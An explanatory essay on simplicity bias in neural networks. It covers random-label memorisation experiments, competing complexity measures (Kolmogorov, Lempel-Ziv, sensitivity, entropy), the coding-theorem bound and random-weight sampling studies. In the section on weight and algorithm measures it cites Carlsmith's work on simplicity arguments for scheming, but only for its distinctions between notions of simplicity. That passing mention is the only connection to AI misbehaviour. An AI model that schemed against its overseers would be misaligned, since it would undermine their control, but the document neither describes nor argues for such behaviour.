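# Simplicity bias in neural networks: what it means, when it holds, and when learned functions turn out convoluted

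## Why it is a puzzle that neural networks generalise

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to favour simple functions over complicated ones when both fit the training examples equally well. Machine learning researchers mostly use the idea to explain why a neural network large enough to memorise its entire training data can still give good answers on new examples, which older statistical theory gave little reason to expect. "Simple" can mean several things here, and a network may compute a simple function in a complicated way.

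A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To classify a photograph, a computer multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear step, and repeats this over several layers to produce a score for each possible label. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. The training program uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. In the usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, each step uses only a small batch of the examples.

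Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training, and it estimates how often the network would err on new data of the same kind. A network generalises when it performs well on both the training examples and the test examples.

### Counting the functions that fit

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) study Boolean functions of seven bits. Such a function takes a string of seven zeros and ones and returns a zero or a one. There are 2⁷ = 128 such strings, so a table with 128 rows can represent any such function. Each row can hold either answer, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

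If one table is the target and a learner sees the answers in 64 of its rows, the other 64 rows could each hold either answer. So 2⁶⁴ functions, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, are interpolants, meaning they give the right answer on every training example.

Suppose the learner picks an interpolant at random. On any unseen row, half of the interpolants return 1 and half return 0, so the learner does no better than chance. Only about one interpolant in 220 billion gets 58 or more of the 64 unseen rows right. Training on more rows does not improve the learner's expected accuracy on the rows that remain. Even after 127 rows, two functions still fit, and the learner has a 50% chance of getting the last row right.

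A learner needs an inductive bias to beat chance. An inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. No bias is good for every target. Averaged over all the ways the target might fill in the 64 unseen rows, any fixed set of guesses is right exactly half the time, which is a small instance of the "no free lunch" theorems. So a learner that beats chance has a bias that suits the target. Mingard and colleagues found that neural networks beat chance on seven-bit functions when the target is simple. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), a recurring theme of recent work is that large networks do not behave like the random picker.

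### The random-label experiment

In classical statistical learning theory, whether a low training error can be trusted depends on the capacity of the set of functions open to the learner, meaning how flexibly the set can fit any labelling of the examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains this account for philosophers. In the seven-bit case, a function that is wrong on half of the 128 rows has almost no chance of being right on 64 rows drawn at random. If the learner can choose among only a thousand functions, it is very unlikely that any function that bad will fit all 64 rows, so whichever function fits is probably decent. If the learner can choose among all 2¹²⁸ functions, enormous numbers of bad ones will fit, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the function is right on the other rows.

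Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. By classical reasoning, they should overfit, matching accidents of the training sample and failing on other data. However, gradient descent might reach only a small part of what the weights can express, so the effective capacity could still be modest.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. One of their networks, a smaller version of the Inception image classifier, had 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 for every training photograph. Trained on the true labels, it correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. The researchers then gave every training photograph a random label and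 trained the same network again with the same settings. It again fitted the training set perfectly, but it scored only 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%.

| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
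| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training set when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

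When some of the training labels were corrupted, the network still fitted all of them, whatever the proportion of wrong labels. Its test error rose steadily with that proportion until it reached 90%, the rate expected from guessing. Memorising some wrong labels evidently did not stop the network from learning the pattern in the correct ones.

Architecture, size and training settings were the same in the true-label and random-label runs, so capacity alone cannot explain the difference between 86% and 10%. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that limited effective capacity cannot account for it either, because if gradient descent could reach only a small set of functions, training error on the random labels would have been high. These results don't refute the classical theorems, which state when a learner is guaranteed to generalise, because networks generalise without that guarantee.

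Zhang and colleagues also examined regularisers, which are meant to reduce overfitting. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout sets random parts of a layer's output to zero during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. Without data augmentation and weight decay, the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing all three regularisers lowered accuracy more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but guessing would score 0.1%. Regularisers therefore help, sometimes substantially, but they are not the reason that networks generalise at all. They also do not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still matched 91.18% of its random labels, although the small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay.

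Those networks are tiny by current standards, but larger ones memorise as well. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style language models on uniformly random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. The models stored up to about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for a family of small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained on random labels, so the figure depends on the set-up. Morris and colleagues also report that, as training sets grow, models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. Memorising is not enough to fit a training set that exceeds a model's capacity, so generalisation is most puzzling in networks that could have memorised all their training data.

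### Where an explanation can lie

Mingard and colleagues name three places to look: the architecture of the network, the training method and the structure of the data.

The table above gives some evidence that architecture affects generalisation. All three networks have between 1.3 and 1.8 million weights and fit the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies range from 52% to 86%. The two more accurate networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image, while the plain network does not. More generally, the architecture determines which function each setting of the weights produces, and some functions may be produced by far more settings than others.

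Zhang and colleagues show how the training method affects which solution is found in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings can fit the data exactly. If gradient descent starts with every weight at zero, each step adds some multiple of a training example to the weights, so they always remain a combination of training examples. Only one such combination fits exactly, provided no example is a combination of the others. It is the exact fit with the smallest norm, roughly the one with the smallest weights overall. The preference for small weights is a by-product of the training procedure. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, takes as a working hypothesis that training also selects among exact fits in deep networks.

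A solution with a smaller norm does not always generalise better. In a related linear method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the norm is only a very small part of the explanation for generalisation.

The random-label experiment changed only the data, and the networks no longer generalised. A preference for simple functions can help only if the target function is simple in the same sense.

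Researchers disagree about how puzzling this is. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that this behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. His running example is a very high-order polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the order of the term. If the data lie on a straight line, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is that line, because higher-order terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the higher-order terms to fit the noise. Such a model can memorise data but tends to generalise. Wilson calls its preference for lower-order terms a soft inductive bias, because it ranks functions without excluding any.

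He adds that a bound known for decades covers such cases. Before seeing any data, assign each function h a prior probability p(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over n independently drawn examples, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where the true error is the chance of a mistake on a fresh example. Take n = 64 and δ = 0.05 in the seven-bit case. If all 2¹²⁸ functions have equal prior probability, the bound for an interpolant is 85%, which is worse than guessing and so says nothing. For an interpolant with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰, it is 28%. The number of available functions does not appear in the formula at all, only the prior probability of the one that the learner found.

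Sterkenburg and colleagues reply to arguments of this kind that the bound is informative only if the functions that fit have high prior probability, which is an assumption about the problem. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole set of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation, and they suspect that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption seem justified by Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer the simpler explanation. Their objection seems right, though limited. Wilson's argument still removes the apparent paradox, since it shows that memorising noise and generalising from real data are compatible. It doesn't explain why ordinary training should give networks a suitable bias, or why that bias should work on real problems.

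### Learned function and learned algorithm

All of this is about the learned function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a trained network computes. The learned algorithm is the series of internal steps the network uses to compute that function.

Two programs can add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. The first adds the units, carries a one if necessary and adds the tens. The second looks up sums of single digits in a table, handles numbers ending in 9 by rounding up and subtracting one afterwards, keeps a separate list for doubles, and uses a long file of special cases for the rest. If the second program has no mistakes, both return the same answer for all 10,000 pairs. They then compute the same simple function, even though the first program takes a few lines and the second takes pages.

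When the set of inputs is finite, comparing two programs' outputs on every input shows whether they compute the same function, but not whether they run the same algorithm. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) notes that infinitely many algorithms compute any given function on such a set. According to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also share the algorithm and the basic machinery that runs it.

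The gap appears even in very small networks. XOR is the function of two bits that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One can build it as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The outputs are identical, so a low test error doesn't show which combination of logical steps a network uses, or where in the network each step takes place. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses a small XOR network to show that an explanation of how it works must supply both.

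Knowing which functions training favours would help people predict what a network will do on untested inputs. Researchers who hope to understand how networks work internally also need the learned algorithm to be simple enough for a person to follow. A simple learned function does not guarantee a simple algorithm.

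## Ways to measure simplicity, and where they disagree

Researchers have proposed more than a dozen measures of how simple a trained network is. Some depend only on the learned function, so two networks with identical outputs get identical scores. Others depend on the weights or on the learned algorithm. The choice matters because the same function can be very simple by one measure and as complex as possible by another.

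### Measures of the learned function

The table of a Boolean function of seven bits has 128 rows. Reading the outputs from top to bottom gives a string of 128 bits, so any measure of a string's simplicity also applies to the function.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short loop can print 0101… to any length, while a string without any pattern needs a program that contains the string itself. Most strings are patternless. There are fewer than 2¹¹⁸ programs shorter than 118 bits, so they can output fewer than one in 1,024 of the 128-bit strings.

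Lempel-Ziv complexity is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. An algorithm splits the string into pieces from left to right, ending each piece as soon as it stops matching anything earlier in the string, so a repetitive string yields few pieces. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) averages the number of pieces from a forward and a backward reading, then multiplies by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 7 for its 128-bit strings. It assigns constant strings the minimum score of 7.

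Entropy depends only on the balance of 0s and 1s. If p is the share of rows that hold a 1, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split. *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that a lopsided function always has a fairly short formula. If the rarer answer appears in t rows, fewer than 2 × 7 × t connectives such as AND and OR are enough to write the function. This limit is 42 for t = 3. For an even split (t = 64) it is 896, which is so high that it rules out almost nothing, so a function with high entropy may be simple or complex.

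Sensitivity is the average number of single-bit changes to an input that change the output:

s(f) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σₓ (number of the n single-bit changes to x that change f(x))

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. A function that depends on only k of its input bits has sensitivity at most k.

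Fourier degree comes from another way of writing a Boolean function, as a weighted sum of parities. The parity of a set of bits records whether an odd number of them are 1. If −1 stands for the bit 1 and +1 for the bit 0, the parity of a set of bits is simply their product. The AND of two bits a and b is then

½ + ½a + ½b − ½ab

The degree is the size of the largest set of bits with a non-zero weight, which is 2 for AND. Sensitivity equals the average size of these sets when each counts in proportion to its squared weight. For AND, that gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.

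The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs that have a nearby input with a different output. For bit strings, "nearby" means differing by one bit. For photographs, it means within a chosen distance, and researchers compute the ratio over a sample of images. The ratio estimates how dense the network's decision boundaries are around the inputs. A decision boundary is where the output switches from one label to another.

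When inputs are continuous, complexity usually means how wiggly the function is. *Neural Redshift* (2024) evaluates a network on a grid of points and measures the average frequency, average polynomial order and compressibility of its outputs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines complexity by the relative size of a function's highest-order derivatives. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits polynomials to the network's output along straight lines between pairs of data points. Its "effective degree" is the average degree of the polynomials' terms, weighted by the size of their coefficients, so it depends on where the data lie as well as on the function.

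### Four functions, scored

The table compares a constant function, a function that copies one of its input bits, the parity of all seven bits, and a function drawn at random.

| Measure | Constant | One input bit | Parity | Random function (typical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Critical sample ratio | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Average sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Fourier degree | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
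| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 7 | 21 or 28 | 91 | about 150 |

All five measures give the constant function their lowest complexity score, but they agree on little else. Entropy and the critical sample ratio give a function that copies one input bit the highest possible score, the same as parity. Both functions output 1 on half the rows of the truth table, which maximizes entropy, and every input has a neighbour with the opposite output, so the critical sample ratio is also at its maximum.

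The measures disagree most about parity. One line of code can compute it by counting the 1s in the input and checking whether the total is odd. But changing any bit of any input flips the answer, so parity has the highest possible sensitivity, twice that of a typical random function. Its Lempel-Ziv complexity is between those of the single bit and the random function. So a network that avoids parity is biased towards simplicity if "simple" means insensitive, but seems not to be if it means easy to program.

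The scores also depend on choices unrelated to the function, such as the order of the truth table's rows. The listed Lempel-Ziv scores assume numerical order. If each row's input instead differs from the previous one in a single bit (a Gray code), parity's outputs become 0101… and its score drops from 91 to 21. The Lempel-Ziv score can therefore change substantially between two simple orders, although Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that row order hardly matters as long as it is simple. Their claim is reasonable for Kolmogorov complexity.

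Formula length has the same weakness. The parity of seven bits, written as an OR of ANDs, needs 64 terms that each mention all seven bits, and 64 is the most terms any seven-bit function needs. If the notation includes XOR, parity needs only six connectives.

Small changes to a definition can also change how parity ranks. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a measure, introduced by Franco and Anthony, that adds the share of single-bit changes that flip the output to the share of two-bit changes that do. Parity scores 1 + 0 = 1, because single-bit changes always flip it and two-bit changes never do. A random function scores about the same, ½ + ½ = 1, although it has only half the sensitivity of parity.

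### Measures of the weights and the algorithm

The norm of a network's weights is usually the square root of the sum of their squares. It can differ between two networks that compute the same function. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change the network's output. But if both weights start at 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01. Sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights move, can also change under such rescaling.

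The other common measures count what the network uses. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in it. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 can be written as the product of a 100 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 100 matrix, which takes 400 numbers instead of 10,000. Researchers also count the non-zero weights, or the units that contribute to the output. Two-part description length is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis plus the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis. For a network, the first part might be the number of bits needed to write down the weights as precisely as the task requires. Another measure, the learning coefficient from singular learning theory, reflects how freely the weights can vary around a solution without raising the loss.

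None of these quite measures the learned algorithm. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* separates two ideas that people often conflate when they call a network's algorithm simple. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the code needed to write the same algorithm in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is, roughly, the number of weights the network uses to encode it. Carlsmith prefers the latter because it involves no arbitrary programming language and concerns a resource that training has to economise on, though he leaves open how to measure it. Measuring re-writing simplicity also requires working out what the algorithm is, which is usually the hard part.

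A measure of weights can be turned into a measure of functions by taking the lowest score among all the weight settings that compute a given function. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, does this for looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly, and restricts their weights to a fixed grid of values. As the function's Kolmogorov complexity K grows, the ratio between the smallest possible norm (suitably scaled) and K / log₂ K approaches 1. The logarithm appears because most of the information lies in which weights are non-zero, and the number of bits needed to specify one weight's position grows logarithmically with the number of possible positions. If the ratio were already close to 1 at K = 1,000,000 bits, the smallest network would need about 50,000 non-zero weights.

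This theorem links weights to programs, but its practical use is limited. It holds in the limit of very complex functions, so it implies nothing about a 128-row table. It also concerns the best possible weights, which ordinary training may never find. The norm of a trained network can even be a misleading guide to how well it generalises. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 27 different settings and compared each network's norm with its generalisation gap, the difference between its training and test accuracy. Networks with larger norms tended to have smaller gaps.

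### Why Kolmogorov complexity does not settle the matter

Kolmogorov complexity seems like the natural way to settle disagreements between measures, because the others capture only particular kinds of pattern, while a program can exploit any pattern that a computer can generate. For example, the first 128 binary digits of π after the point have a Lempel-Ziv score of about 150, the same as a random string, although a short program can produce any number of digits of π.

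No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The second program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, trace the idea back to Berry's paradox about "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words", a phrase that defines the integer in ten. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but in general it can't prove that the latest one is the shortest. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) calls this a major drawback.

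A deeper difficulty is that the shortest program depends on the programming language. The standard answer is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c

The proof is that someone who has a program in V can run it in U by putting a V interpreter, written in U, in front of it. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string, so switching from V to U adds at most that length. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as an example, and points out that this constant may be large but stops mattering once strings are long enough.

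A string of 128 bits is too short for its Kolmogorov complexity to be nearly independent of the language used to describe it. Kolmogorov, as quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, expected the values given by reasonable languages to differ by no more than "hundreds of bits". He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace*, which runs to millions of characters, is well defined for practical purposes. But the complexities of functions of seven input bits span only about 128 bits, so an uncertainty of hundreds of bits is larger than the whole range.

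For example, the Python expression `bin(n).count("1")%2` gives the parity of row n. Its 19 characters take 152 bits at eight bits each, which is more than the 128 bits of the table, even without the loop over the rows. A more compact language would make the program shorter than the table, but then whether parity counts as simple depends on the language. With 20 input bits, the table has 1,048,576 rows and the expression is still 152 bits, so the claim that parity is simple is safe only for long inputs.

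A contrived language can distort complexity even more. For any patternless table R, we can define a language in which the one-bit program "1" prints R, and every other program is a "0" followed by ordinary code. This language can do everything the ordinary one can, but R now has a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of every other string rises by one bit. *LT^2C^2* (2013) also notes that any given sequence is minimally complex on some machine, and treats the constant as a fundamental problem for short sequences. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the reverse case, a machine on which a string of all zeros counts as more complex than any other string of its length.

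The invariance theorem doesn't exclude such languages. Most people would call them cheating, and in a sense they are, but rejecting them relies on some prior idea of which languages are natural. Carlsmith suspects that many discussions tacitly assume "simplicity realism", the view that there is one objective simplicity that all the measures track imperfectly. He doesn't assume it himself, though he grants that the measures often agree.

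### How far agreement between measures goes

If several imperfect measures give the same result, the choice among them may not matter. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a small network with seven input bits 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. The functions that appeared frequently had low complexity whether scored by Lempel-Ziv complexity, entropy, formula length, critical sample ratio or the Franco and Anthony measure. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared four measures on 200,000 random networks, also with seven input bits, and found that sensitivity correlated significantly with the others.

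This is good evidence that the result is not specific to one formula, but weaker evidence that the measures are interchangeable, because the correlations hold among the functions that random networks produce. Constant and nearly constant functions score low on every measure, so a sample rich in them will show agreement. Functions like parity, on which the measures would disagree, hardly ever turn up. Bhattamishra and colleagues found no instance of five-bit parity among 10 million random transformers. Among LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a memory, about one in 30,000 computed it. Uniform sampling of five-bit functions would produce it less than once in two billion draws.

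Random LSTMs produce parity tens of thousands of times more often than drawing functions uniformly at random would, even though parity is maximally sensitive, meaning that flipping any input bit changes its output. Random transformers, however, seem biased against it. A simplicity measure that depends only on the function can't explain both results.

Functions that score the same on one measure can also differ on another. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on target functions that all had an entropy of exactly 1. Test error still varied considerably and rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity, so entropy alone doesn't account for how well the networks generalised. The researchers call entropy a weak measure and leave open which measure best captures the regularity of real-world data.

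According to Bhattamishra and colleagues, functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but the reverse is not always true. Parity on long inputs, for example, can be computed by a short program but is highly sensitive. Evidence that networks prefer low-sensitivity functions is therefore evidence that they prefer a particular subset of the functions with short programs, not that they prefer short programs in general.

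### The risk of circularity

With so many measures available, it is easy to choose one because it matches what networks do. In the extreme case, if "simple" is defined as "what networks learn easily", the claim that networks learn simple functions is true by definition, whatever they learn.

Carlsmith states this objection in general form. He uses "trivial simplicity" to mean calling a hypothesis simpler just because it has a higher prior probability. Occam's razor is a substantive claim only if simplicity is defined independently of probability, because otherwise simpler hypotheses would be more probable by definition.

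Because we can choose the language in which functions are described, it is easy to define simplicity circularly. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f, and build a code that gives each function a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. A function that turns up once in 1,024 draws gets ten bits. This is a legitimate way to describe functions, but it makes the probable functions simple by construction, and would do so even for an architecture that generalised terribly. Musat, citing earlier critics, notes that on finite data one could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity.

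Milder versions of this problem are hard to avoid, though nobody in this literature does anything so blatant. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks beat an unbiased learner even on some non-random functions with the maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity. They suggest that the networks' bias reflects a stronger notion of complexity than Lempel-Ziv. They may well be right, since Lempel-Ziv also assigns high complexity to the digits of π, which a short program can generate. But if researchers attributed every mismatch to the measure, no experiment could count against simplicity bias. Similarly, Zhang, Li and colleagues tried several ways of weighting the terms in their effective degree and kept the one that performed best. Their measure also predicted the generalisation gap in other architectures and on other data, which is the kind of check such tuning needs.

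A claim of simplicity bias can be refuted only if researchers fix the measure in advance, including details such as the row order or the programming language. They also need to specify what the learned functions are supposed to be simpler than. In experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, LSTMs with weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 computed functions with lower sensitivity than uniformly drawn functions, but higher sensitivity than the functions transformers computed. Whether those LSTMs favour low sensitivity therefore depends on the comparison.

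Finally, a claim of simplicity bias needs a prediction that could fail, and the term covers predictions of different strength. In *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map*, a paper on input-output systems in general, Hamzi and Dingle (2024) use the term for anything from a loose tendency for complex outputs to be rarer to a specific upper limit on probability that falls at a predicted rate as complexity rises. In one of their plots, the limit fell more slowly than predicted, and they still counted the result as simplicity bias, which it was in the loose sense. The strict prediction is more informative because a result like this can contradict it.

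It must also be clear whether a prediction is about individual functions or levels of complexity. Of the Boolean functions of seven bits, two are constant and about 2.4 × 10³⁷ output equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Even if a network were a trillion times as likely to produce each constant function as each evenly split one, it would almost never produce a constant function. P(f) would then be much higher for simple functions, while P(K), the probability of getting some function of complexity K, would be concentrated on complex ones.

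Parity on long inputs meets all these conditions, so it gives a clean test of the two measures. Networks should learn parity more easily than most functions of the same number of bits if program length is the right measure, but should find it among the hardest if sensitivity is. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which transformers struggled to generalise on parity while recurrent networks such as LSTMs did better. For transformers, this supports sensitivity over program length. The LSTM results fit sensitivity less well, so a measure may describe the bias of one architecture but not another.

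## Evidence from networks with random weights

A neural network starts training with random weights, which already define a function. If the architecture is biased towards simple functions, that bias should appear before training. Researchers can check this by sampling random weights and examining the functions they produce.

For functions of seven bits, a program draws every weight at random, often from a bell curve centred on zero, runs the network on all 128 inputs and records which function it computes. After many rounds, the share of draws that produced a function f estimates P(f). The parameter-function map assigns a function to each setting of the weights. P(f) includes all the settings that compute f, however they compute it, so this kind of sampling doesn't show which algorithms the networks use.

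Valle Pérez and colleagues repeatedly drew random weights for a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and counted how often each function appeared. The counts fit Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having a probability of 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common function appears in about 1.1% of draws. If all 2¹²⁸ possible functions were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly not contain the same function twice. The number 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, so the curve has no adjustable parameters. Drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the result. If the curve holds for even the rarest functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but the largest sample, of ten billion draws, is only big enough to confirm the first ten or so.

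### The coding-theorem bound

The most common functions in these samples are simple, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, a paper about evolution, explains the idea with monkeys at keyboards. A monkey that types 128 random bits produces any given string with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Suppose instead that the monkey types random programs and a computer runs them. If some 30-bit program prints a string, the monkey will type that program about once in 2³⁰ attempts, so the string has a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰. A patternless string has no such short program. Levin's coding theorem states that when a general-purpose computer runs random programs, the probability of an output x is 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

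A neural network is not a general-purpose computer that runs its weights as a program. However, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for a much wider class of maps. Applied to networks, it is

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a computable stand-in such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. The 2019 perceptron paper by Mingard and colleagues estimates a roughly as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible functions, divided by the highest complexity score. With seven input bits there are 2^128 possible functions and the highest score is about 150, so a is about 128/150, or 0.85. Ten extra points of complexity then lower the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of about 370.

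The bound needs several conditions, which Valle Pérez and colleagues check for neural networks:

- The map must be much simpler than its typical output. The recipe "read the weights, fill in the network, run it on every input" stays short as the number of input bits n grows, while a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits to write down.
- There must be many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can have more inputs leading to them than others do. Here the inputs are weight settings, and enormous numbers of them compute the same function.
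- The number of possible outputs must be large.
- The map must be non-linear, because linear maps show no bias.
- The map must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which are simple but look complex to a compression program.

The last condition is the least understood. The evidence for it is that the samples contained no function with both a high probability and a high Lempel-Ziv score.

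Even when these conditions hold, the bound sets only an upper limit on a function's probability. A function must be simple to be likely, but simplicity doesn't guarantee that it is. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* reports that many maps give some simple outputs a very low probability, and its examples include a network with seven inputs. So parity can have a short program and still almost never appear among random transformers.

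The bound also doesn't explain why a map is biased. A map that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions the same probability would satisfy it. The argument only implies that any bias is towards simplicity. Since the architecture enters only through a and b, the bound can't account for much of the difference between architectures. The rigorous version concerns true Kolmogorov complexity in the limit of very complex outputs. According to Mingard and colleagues, nobody fully understands why the formula works so well for small systems and compression scores.

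### A case that can be worked by hand

Proving that a bias exists requires analyzing how a particular network computes its output. The 2019 paper does this for the perceptron, which has no hidden layers. A perceptron multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero.

With two input bits and no threshold (no extra constant in the sum), the input 00 always gives a sum of zero, so its output is always 0. If the first weight is larger in absolute size than the second, the signs of the two weights determine the outputs for the other three inputs.

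| Signs of the weights | Output for 10 | Output for 01 | Output for 11 | Inputs mapped to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| + − | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| − + | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| − − | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If positive and negative weights are equally likely, each row has a probability of 1/4. If the second weight is larger instead, the middle two rows swap, but the four counts stay the same. So the number of inputs mapped to 1 is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

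Mingard and colleagues prove the same for any number of inputs n. They hold the absolute sizes of the weights fixed and vary only the signs. There are 2ⁿ patterns of signs, and they show that each gives a different count. Since there are also 2ⁿ possible counts, from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, every count has a probability of exactly 2⁻ⁿ. The result holds for any weight distribution that stays the same when the sign of any weight is flipped, including the usual ones.

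With seven binary inputs, the perceptron therefore maps exactly t of the 128 possible inputs to 1 with probability 1/128, for every t from 0 to 127. For functions drawn uniformly, this count nearly always lies between 47 and 81. The perceptron can compute only one function with a count of 0 and seven with a count of 1, but far more with counts near the middle. Since every count is equally likely, the constant function has probability 1/128, the seven functions with a count of 1 average 1/896 each, and those with counts near the middle average much less. Individual functions with low entropy are therefore more likely on average.

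Some functions also appear more often than others with the same entropy. Among the functions that map 64 inputs to 1, which all have the maximum entropy, the seven most frequent in the samples were the ones that copy a single input bit. This bias was weaker when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution than when they were drawn from a normal distribution, while the theorem about counts holds for both.

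The perceptron is a poor model of modern networks because it cannot compute XOR or most other Boolean functions. But the theorem proves something that the coding-theorem argument has to assume.

### Weakening the bias

The bias of random networks towards simple functions is only correlated with the generalisation of trained networks, and some other property of networks might produce that generalisation. A better test would weaken the bias and see whether generalisation suffers. In their 2025 paper on Occam's razor, Mingard and colleagues criticise earlier work, including their own, because it typically had no way to test this.

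The researchers used tanh networks. Tanh is an activation function, the non-linear step between layers, and it maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The behaviour of a deep tanh network depends on σ_w, the spread of its initial weights. When the spread is small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. When it is large enough, the network becomes chaotic: small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and flipping one input bit can change the output unpredictably.

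The main experiment used fully connected networks with seven input bits and ten layers of width 40, which are provably large enough to represent all 2¹²⁸ functions. The researchers drew 100 million sets of weights for each of several values of σ_w between 1 and 8. At σ_w = 1, the probabilities resembled those of ReLU networks. As σ_w rose, the bias towards simple functions weakened.

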